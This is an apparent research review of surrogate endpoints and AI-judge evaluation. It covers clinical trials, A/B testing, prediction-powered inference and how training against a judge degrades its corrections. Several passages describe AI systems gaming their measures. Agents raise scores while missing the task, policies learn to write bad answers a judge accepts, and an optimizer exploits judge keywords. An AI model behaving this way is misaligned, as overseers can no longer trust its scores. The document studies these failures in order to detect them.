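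In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is a stand-in's score and lacks the independence that Petri had in the main experiment.

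Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that someone already knows how to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing the rest of safety research to AI agents could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. Where no benchmark exists, people have to catch the agents' mistakes, and the low agreement among the *TASTE* researchers suggests that this could be unreliable.

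The agents' work can be hard to read even when it has a score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents often raised the score while missing the point of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

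## Conditions under which an early measure can replace a late one

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, which put them at higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

Its researchers tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide:

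| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Every patient who entered the comparison had responded to a drug, as judged by heart recordings, yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

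A *surrogate* is an early measure that researchers use to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome. AI developers can use thumbs-up ratings, test scores or a week of user activity as surrogates. Medical researchers and online companies have spent decades working out when to trust surrogates.

### Prentice's criterion

In the year of the CAST report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome. To put this into practice, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

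$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S).$$

Statisticians also write this as $Y \perp T \mid S$, meaning Y is independent of T given S. Among patients with the same surrogate history, those who took the drug must die at the same rate as those who didn't. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, or the condition would be useless.

Under this criterion, a drug that reduces a dangerous heart rhythm should reduce deaths. Deaths rose in CAST, so the most likely explanation is that the drugs also affected survival in some way that counting extra heartbeats did not measure.

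Whether an early measure can replace a late one depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. A cholesterol drug can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

The criterion has been more useful as an idea than as a test. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, write that it has not led to convincing claims that any particular measure is a surrogate. The criterion also concerns groups, not individuals. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, constructed a case that satisfies the criterion, where the treatment raises the success rate by 3 percentage points but leaves 23.5% of people worse off.

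### The surrogate paradox

A drug can fail even if it has no side effects and acts only through the surrogate. *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate helps the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example about heart drugs. Applied to 1,000 patients, the example has 700 who are robust and 300 who are fragile. Robust patients nearly always survive, whatever their heart rhythm. Fragile patients survive 98% of the time with a normal rhythm and never without one.

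| | Robust (700) | Fragile (300) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 14 | 294 | 308 |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 693 | 237 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 686 | 288 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 693 | 232 | 925 |

The drug gives a normal heart rhythm to 622 more people, who hardly need it, and kills 49 others by disturbing a rhythm their lives depend on. An AI assistant could similarly earn better ratings on thousands of easy questions while getting worse at the few where a mistake does serious harm.

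Yin and colleagues trace the paradox to a hidden difference in patients' robustness, which affects both rhythm and survival. If it did not affect both, the drug's effect on survival would equal its effect on rhythm multiplied by rhythm's effect on survival, so two positive effects would give a positive result.

### Why correlation is not enough

In breast cancer research, one early measure predicts what happens to patients but not what treatments do. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon finds no tumor left. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no tumor left had later events such as recurrence or death at less than half the rate of the other patients. Yet treatments that made tumors disappear more often did not reliably improve long-term results.

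Buyse and colleagues describe how researchers measure this second relationship, known as *trial-level surrogacy*. For each randomized trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. To measure how well the first effect predicts the second, they calculate R², the share of the variation across trials in the second effect that the first accounts for. When the surrogate was tumor disappearance, R² was 0.03.

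One reason for the difference is that patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whatever the treatment. Doctors also react to the surrogate, for example by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients who still have a tumor. If the stronger drugs work, they can cancel the advantage of the treatment that did better at first.

Some surrogates meet these conditions. In eight trials of drugs for an early form of breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, R² between effects on survival without a recurrence and effects on overall survival was 0.85 after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. This surrogate could cut the wait for results roughly in half, because it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die.

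### The surrogate index

Many organizations have no collection of past trials, but they do have old records that contain both early measures and late outcomes. The *surrogate index*, a method from the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines those records with a short experiment. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, review how it works. The old records supply a prediction of the late outcome from the early measures S and background facts X:

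$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X].$$

The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for people who received the treatment, minus the average for those who didn't.

Suppose 60% of people who used a chatbot on at least three days in their first week are still subscribers a year later, compared with 20% of everyone else. A new version raises the share of frequent users from 50% to 60%. The predicted one-year retention rate therefore rises from 40% to 44%, and the company has this estimate of a 4-percentage-point gain after a week instead of a year.

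The method needs three assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Under training against the early measure |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding in the experiment | Nothing related to the outcome decides who gets the new version | Usually holds, since the developer can assign users at random |
| Surrogacy | Among people with the same S and X, the version they got makes no difference to Y | Tends to fail |
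| Comparability | The same S and X predict the same Y in the old records and in the experiment | Tends to fail as a result |

Suppose developers train the chatbot to bring people back during the first week, and it learns to end each conversation on a cliffhanger. The 60% figure came from people who returned because they found the chatbot useful. If the people who become frequent users because of the cliffhangers cancel as often as infrequent users, the true effect is zero, but the index still predicts 4 points.

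Users of the old version still behave as the records predict, so surrogacy fails first. Comparability then fails too, because the experiment includes people who no longer fit the old pattern. For instance, an index based only on the first ratings from Liang and colleagues' shoppers would have predicted almost no difference between two chatbots that led to very different purchases.

Statistical adjustment can repair some failures. Hung and Chen use additional variables to correct for hidden traits, such as motivation, that can affect both early and late results. On data from Job Corps, an American job-training program, their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. But their method can't correct for an effect that bypasses the early measures. Neither dataset shows such an effect, because the old records don't include who got the treatment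 and the experiment doesn't include the late outcome.

### Past changes to AI products

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applied trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Companies often test a new prompt or model offline, on a fixed set of tasks, before trying it on users. They can then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Schultzberg asks when the offline result can replace the A/B test.

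Each past change now plays the part of a clinical trial. For example, a company might have records of 200 changes to a customer-support agent. The offline test measures how often a judge considers the agent's replies correct, and the A/B test measures how often customers' problems stay solved for a week without help from a person. If $\tau_S$ is a change's true effect on the offline test and $\tau_Y$ its true effect on users, then

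$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_S, \tau_Y)^2}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)\,\text{Var}(\tau_Y)}.$$

Satisfying Prentice's criterion does not guarantee a high R². Suppose each change raises the offline score by 1 or 2 points, and a coin toss determines whether a higher score helps or hurts users under that change. The score could fully account for each change's effect on users, but the size of the increase would not predict whether the next change will help them.

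A company sees only noisy estimates of both effects, and the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's main example, true differences between changes make up 80% of the variation in the offline results and 50% in the A/B results. A true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. A company that knows the size of the noise can correct for it, although the corrected figure is still imprecise with a few hundred changes.

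Schultzberg then works out a rule for deciding which changes need an A/B test. A change launches without a test if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, and is dropped if the chance that it would help is at most 10%. Every other change goes to an A/B test.

| True R² | Offline gain needed to launch | Launched untested | Dropped untested | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
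| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent offline test, most changes still need an A/B test. The exact shares depend on the example's other numbers, such as a typical spread of 2 points in offline effects, and on the assumption that effects follow a normal distribution.

The R² values in the table are assumptions. Schultzberg's only real data come from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described the article, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, R² was 0.023 after correction for noise. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every change to an A/B test. A clear headline can satisfy a reader's curiosity without a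 click, so the low R² is unsurprising and is weak evidence about better-matched tests.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The offline score often comes from an AI judge, and its mistakes do less harm if they affect both versions equally. Suppose a share p of a version's answers is good. The judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of bad answers it rejects. Its pass rate is

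$$Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

If Se and Sp are the same for both versions, subtracting the old version's pass rate from the new one's leaves

$$(Se + Sp - 1)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}).$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% shrinks every effect to 85% of its true size. This never turns a gain into a loss, and R² stays the same if the same factor applies to every past change. If the judge's accuracy varies between changes for reasons unrelated to their effects, R² falls.

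Unequal errors are much more dangerous:

| How the judge treats the new version | Truly good answers, old to new | Judge's pass rate, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the old one | 63% to 65% | 58.55% to 60.25% |
| Passes 87% of its good answers, not 90% | 63% to 65% | 58.55% to 58.30% |
| Passes 15% of its bad answers, not 5% | 65% to 63% | 60.25% to 62.25% |

The middle row is Schultzberg's example, in which a slight dislike of the new version's style turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25. The bottom row applies the same formula to a policy that has learned to write bad answers the judge accepts. A real loss of 2 points then looks like a gain of 2. Training against a judge pushes toward this case because it rewards those answers.

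Testing on more tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. If the company knows only that sensitivity and specificity may each differ by up to 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. People can narrow this range by labeling a sample of answers from both versions.

### What online companies have found

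Large online platforms have far more experience with this problem than AI developers do. Many run over 10,000 experiments a year, most of them too short to measure the quarterly or yearly results the companies care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop.

In online experiments, effects often grow or shrink over time but seldom change direction. At Pinterest, an experiment with notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, so the early result exaggerated the benefit but got its direction right. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest surrogate, a short-run reading of the same metric, is often hard to beat.

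The exceptions cluster around a few kinds of change, including pricing, aggressive money-making in games and the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook weakened its ranking rules against clickbait and other low-quality content | Most measures of activity were higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
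| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often |

In all four cases, the version that was worse for users produced more activity at first. AI developers should worry about this pattern in particular, because training a model to increase activity would reward it for finding such changes.

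To validate a surrogate, companies check whether decisions based on it match those from long experiments. The experts agreed that this requires at least a few such experiments. They preferred surrogates learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, because people with more free time are more active both now and later, whatever the company does. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

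Experiments can also mislead, because if one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, both its early and late results will look better. Comparing estimated effects across many experiments can then show a strong relationship even when none of the changes did anything. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, errors with a correlation of 0.5 made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98. Companies can avoid this bias by splitting each experiment's users at random, then taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other.

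The reassuring evidence also has gaps. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effects are very large, especially if they are bad, so long experiments provide little evidence about serious harm. The late outcomes in these studies are mostly business results, such as whether people keep using a product. A chatbot that kept its users for years by giving them comforting but false advice would look successful on both the early and late measures.

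### When the next change is unlike the last

All these methods assume that the next change will resemble past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the analysis, and it can fail. In ten trials of treatments for advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse predicted the effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. In a later set of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that patients could take after their disease got worse.

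People can also break the relationship between an early measure and a late one by acting on it. One workshop participant described a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then starts sending a notification every seven days. Training does this on a larger scale by searching huge numbers of possible answers for those that raise the measure. The platforms' good record comes largely from changes that people designed, so it may not carry over to changes that an algorithm found by optimizing the surrogate.

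One reply is to compare only similar changes, because mixing different kinds can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose prompt changes tend to lower both measures slightly, while new models tend to raise both. The offline score may predict nothing within either group, but the combined data can still show an R² of 0.81. Schultzberg advises companies to define the groups before looking at the results, then check the predictions against changes left out of the analysis.

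Sorting changes into groups helps only with differences that the company knows about. Schultzberg also simulated a case in which one change in five followed a different pattern that the company didn't know about. The estimated R² was nearly right, at 0.34 instead of 0.33, but 26% of the changes launched under the rule failed to help users, when the rule was supposed to keep that share to 10% or less.

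Human judgment can fill some of that gap. Sigerson and colleagues think managers may appropriately adjust a forecast if they know how a change differs from earlier ones. Similarly, if a developer knows that a model was trained directly on the offline test, they have good reason to distrust a high score on it, regardless of the historical R².

The most dependable response is to keep checking whether high scores still predict a benefit to users, which a company can no longer learn once it launches high-scoring changes without A/B tests. Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and launches about 19 of them untested. Partway through the simulation, large offline gains stop helping users. The share of launches that fail to help then rises from about 6% to 31%, but a monitor that tracks the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

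When the simulated company instead ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would have launched untested, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. That cut the number of failed launches after the break from 59 to 23 per run. By then, even the best possible cutoff on the offline test would have left at least a 21% chance of failure, so the company went back to testing every change on users.

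## Measuring the gap with a small sample of final judgments

In Schultzberg's simulation, the company learned from randomly chosen A/B tests that its offline test had stopped working. A developer can also measure how far off a stand-in is by giving it and the final judge the same small random set of answers, an *audit sample*, and comparing their verdicts. The developer can then correct the stand-in's results on the cases the final judge never saw.

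Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The developer picks 200 of them at random and sends them to the final judge:

| | Final judge passes | Final judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 124 | 36 | 160 |
| AI judge fails | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The raw figure of 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but that error doesn't include the AI judge's bias. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% confidence intervals from a cheap judge's raw scores, none of the intervals in 50 repetitions contained the average score from GPT-5, their gold judge. After a correction based on a sample of GPT-5's scores, about 95% of the intervals did.

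The correction is needed even when the judges agree closely. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which an AI judge could score 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, and still lead to false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Subtracting the average difference

The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) subtracts the average difference between the two judges:

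$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(f_j - y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the AI judge's pass rate on all the answers and $m$ is the size of the audit sample. The AI judge's verdict on answer j is $f_j$ and the final judge's is $y_j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the example, the AI judge passed 30 more of the 200 answers than the final judge did, a difference of 15 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 80% − 15%, or 65%.

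The other 9,800 answers help correct for an unlucky sample. They made no difference here, because the final judge also passed 65% of the sample. But suppose the sample had happened to contain easier answers, and the AI judge had passed 168 and the final judge 138. The final judge's labels alone would give 69%, but the corrected rate would still be 65%.

The method assumes that the audit sample is a random draw from the answers it is meant to correct, and assumes nothing about how the AI judge goes wrong. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

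Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which for n answers is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\text{Var}(f-y)}{m}.$$

The difference f − y is 1 for 36 answers, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 42/200 − 0.15², or 0.1875. The standard error is therefore about 3.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the final judge's 200 labels alone. Reaching the same standard error without the AI judge would take about 239 labels, so the AI judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce the error about as much as 19% more labels from the final judge would.

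A refinement called PPI++ gives the AI judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this is nearly the same as averaging the final judge's pass rates for the answers the AI judge passed and those it failed, weighted by each group's share of all answers. The final judge passed 77.5% of the first group and 15% of the second, so the estimate is 0.8 × 77.5% + 0.2 × 15%, which is again 65%. The standard error falls to 2.9 points, so using the AI judge's verdicts now improves precision as much as collecting about 37% more labels from the final judge would.

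Arawjo gives a formula for how many labels an audit sample is worth with this refinement:

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/n)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' verdicts. With 200 labels and 10,000 answers, a better judge is worth much more:

| Squared correlation (ρ²) | Labels that the 200 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 249 |
| 0.275 (the example) | 274 |
| 0.4 | 329 |
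| 0.6 | 485 |
| 0.9 | 1,695 |

Collecting more verdicts from the stand-in soon adds little. In the example, even an unlimited number would raise the value of the sample only from 274 labels to 276. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports the same limit in measuring the relevance of shopping search results. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labeled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having people label 60% more searches would. Verdicts on 3,000 searches cut it almost as much.

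Divekar also used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI verdicts to rank three versions of a live search system. An A/B test confirmed the ranking, although the raw AI verdicts had shown no clear difference between the versions.

### Using the judge's error rates

An older method starts from the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. In the example, the AI judge passed 124 of the 130 good answers, a sensitivity of 95.4%, and failed 34 of the 70 bad ones, a specificity of 48.6%. The corrected rate is

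$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.486 - 1}{0.954 + 0.486 - 1} = 0.65.$$

When METR divided its acceptance rates by 68%, it was using the special case in which specificity is 100%.

This method assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audit sample as in the answers to be corrected. They must also add up to more than 100%, as they do for any judge that does better than chance. The variance is approximately

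$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + \frac{\theta^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right],$$

where $m_{\text{good}}$ and $m_{\text{bad}}$ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the audit sample.

In the example, this gives a standard error of 5.6 points, much worse than the 3.4 points from the final judge's labels alone. The method uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the direct evidence that 65% of a random sample was good. Dividing by 0.44² then multiplies the variance by about five, so 200 labels give only as much precision as about 74 labels used directly.

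Chen and colleagues prove that with large random samples, subtracting the average difference is always more precise than this method. Lee and colleagues also work out when their method beats using human labels alone. If the AI judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven AI judges they tested against human votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

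### What a small sample can support

The audit sample in the example shows that the AI judge is too generous, since the gap is 15 points and its margin of error is about 6. Comparing two models is harder. If each has its own sample of 200, the difference between their corrected rates has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the comparison could easily miss a true difference of less than about 9 points. Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores.

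Small samples are also weak evidence about rare failures. If the final judge finds no dangerous answers among 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 of the 10,000 answers.

With very few labels, PPI++ can do worse than ignoring the AI judge. It has to estimate how much weight to give that judge from the same few labels, and a bad estimate adds error. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) reported this problem from experiments, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when it occurs. If the scores are normally distributed and cheap verdicts are unlimited, the method helps only when the correlation between the judges is greater than

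$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-2}}.$$

The threshold correlation is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. Real data can require more labels than the formula implies. In a test on protein data, the correlation was 0.81, so four labels should have been enough, but PPI++ did not help until there were about 10, and a version that avoids using the same labels twice needed about 20.

Readers can't detect this from the reported margin of error, because the usual calculation always produces a narrower interval than the labels alone would. With 20 labels in the protein test, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. The version that avoids using labels twice had more reliable intervals.

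If the AI judge matches the final judge on all 30 answers in a sample, the correction treats the AI judge as perfect, though it could still be wrong on nearly 10% of answers. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the sample, one where the AI judge is too generous and one where it is too strict.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under test and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is not worth using. The judge in the example falls between 0.2 and 0.4, so the developer might gain more from improving it than from running it on more answers.

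Another option accepts a little bias in return for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the labeled sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

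### Where to spend the labels

If a developer audits only the answers that users complained about, the final judge will see too many bad ones, and the correction will be wrong for the rest. The developer can oversample some kinds of answer if they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

Oversampling would hardly help in the example, because the most efficient split is about 165 answers that the AI judge passed and 35 that it failed, almost the same as the 160 and 40 in the random sample. It helps more when only one of the AI judge's two verdicts is reliable. If the final judge agreed with 99% of the AI judge's passes but only half of its fails, using 111 of the 200 labels on the fails would cut the standard error by about a quarter.

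The precision of the sensitivity-specificity method depends on the balance between truly good and truly bad answers in the sample. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each and using the judge's error rates on them to choose the final split. In the example, their variance formula gives a split of 88 good answers and 112 bad ones, which would lower the standard error from 5.6 points to 5.1. A developer can choose the split only if the final judge has already labeled a supply of answers to draw from.

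Labels that developers use to improve the AI judge can't also serve as the audit sample. Even rewording the judge's prompt after looking at a few disagreements fits the judge to those answers, so its errors on them will look too small. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that, after its developers tuned it on 10 cases, matched those cases but not human judgment in general.

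### Why training makes a correction expire

Suppose the developer now trains the policy against the AI judge, and the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 92%. The true rate is still 65%, because the policy has only learned to make more of its bad answers acceptable to the judge. The judge still passes 95.4% of good answers, but its specificity has fallen from 48.6% to 14.3%. The developer doesn't know this, because the only audit sample is from before the training.

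Lee and colleagues point out that their method can still work when the answers to be corrected differ in some ways from the audit sample. To see which ones, suppose instead that the policy stays the same but the questions get harder, so that only 50% of the answers are now good, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change.

| | Harder questions | After training against the judge |
|---|---|---|
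| True rate | 50% | 65% |
| AI judge's pass rate | 73.4% | 92% |
| Corrected with the old average difference | 58.4% | 77% |
| Corrected with the old sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 92.3% |

The sensitivity-specificity method gives exactly the right estimate for the harder questions, but after training its estimate is even further off than the raw pass rate. The method counts the 12-point rise in the pass rate as real improvement and divides it by 0.44, which gives a gain of 27 points.

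This method therefore remains accurate when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's chance of passing a good answer and its chance of passing a bad one both stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this by changing the share of positive cases in the labeled data. The sensitivity-specificity estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while their own method was off by 14 points when the share was 30% or 70% instead of about 51%. With no shift, their method was more accurate.

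Training against a judge can change the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy. In one of Wang's grade-school math experiments, the AI judge's acceptance rate was 24 points above the true accuracy before training and 66 points above it afterward. Subtracting the original 24 points from the later acceptance rate would therefore have overstated the trained policy's accuracy by 42 points.

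A judge's error rates can differ greatly even between models not trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The sensitivity-specificity method, using one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

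Fiedler recommends comparing Se + Sp − 1 between models before applying the same correction to them. In biology, this check clearly showed a problem. In mathematics, it found no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested ways of carrying a correction from one subject to another. Only one method, which adjusts for a change in the share of right answers, did harm on average. Using an equal number of fresh labels from the new subject worked best.

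A correction can remain valid after some changes to a policy. Landesberg and Narayan fitted one to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and it passed their tests on a larger Llama model and on the original with a different system prompt. It failed only on a deliberately unhelpful system. All the systems answered the same prompts, so the failure came from the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested light optimization by revising 40 items over six rounds with feedback from an AI judge. Using a judge from another model family as a check, it found no moderate or large overfitting to the first judge.

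Stronger optimization can find a flaw without being told where it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimizer found that its judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Imitating them raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real improvement.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 new final verdicts for each policy to check whether an old correction still works. With only about 50, the check can easily miss serious damage. In the example, training increased the average difference between the judges from 15 points to 27. A standard test would detect that change only about a third of the time with 50 new verdicts and about 70% of the time with 200. A developer with 200 new verdicts would do better to discard the old correction and calculate a new one.

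A new audit sample removes the bias but can't make the AI judge's verdicts as informative as they were before training. In the example, training lowers the squared correlation between the judges from 0.275 to 0.03. With PPI++, the AI judge's 10,000 verdicts then improve precision only as much as about 3% more final labels would, down from 37%. Subtracting the average difference without PPI++ gives a standard error of 3.6 points, which is worse than using the final judge's labels alone. Heavy training against a judge can therefore increase the need for final verdicts while making the AI judge's verdicts less useful as a supplement to them.

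### When final judges disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that the human judges agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. Without such a rule, there may be no single true rate to estimate. Suppose a large panel of experts would all pass 40 of 100 answers, all fail another 20, and split on each of the remaining 40, with 60% voting to pass. An expert chosen at random would pass 64 answers on average, a majority vote would pass 80, and a rule requiring unanimity would pass 40.

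More labels can make any of these figures more precise, but which one matters depends on how people will use the answers. If one maintainer decides whether to merge a change, the average over individual maintainers is a sensible target. For medical advice that could seriously harm someone, a developer might reasonably require every doctor on a panel to approve.

Combining the ratings into one label for each answer hides this choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that testing AI judges against such labels can lead developers to pick a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one they would have chosen by other methods. A correction also moves the AI judge's results toward the opinions of whoever supplied the labels, so Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers could have produced two different corrected scores for the same summaries.

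Disagreement among experts also affects how to allocate a fixed number of labels. If the target is the average over individual experts, labeling more answers once gives a more precise estimate than labeling fewer answers twice. In the panel example, the standard error is 3.4 points when one randomly chosen expert labels each of 200 answers, and 4.3 points when two experts label each of 100 answers. But the developer can't tell from single labels how much the experts disagree or what a majority would decide, so several experts should label at least part of the sample.

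## Watching for divergence during training, and correcting it

An audit sample shows how far the stand-in has drifted when people collect it. Training may continue for hundreds of steps before the next one, so in between, developers look for signs of trouble that are easier to measure. A warning sign is useful only if it tracks the final judge's verdicts and continues to do so after developers start acting on it, because using it to change the reward or choose which version of the model to keep adds to the optimization pressure.

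### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the policy's probabilities. A policy that can see the rubric usually writes answers that fit it better. If training is teaching the policy what the rubric asks for, the policy should become more likely to write those same answers without seeing the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

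$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right].$$

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the second figure to −0.9, the gap shrinks to −0.1.

In the four medical and science runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise during training will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

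An error of 100 steps may not matter much. In the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and kept most of its gain 250 steps later. Using the gap also costs less than having three leading models grade every answer.

But the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when grading without rubrics. The panel was also made up of models, and each configuration ran only once.

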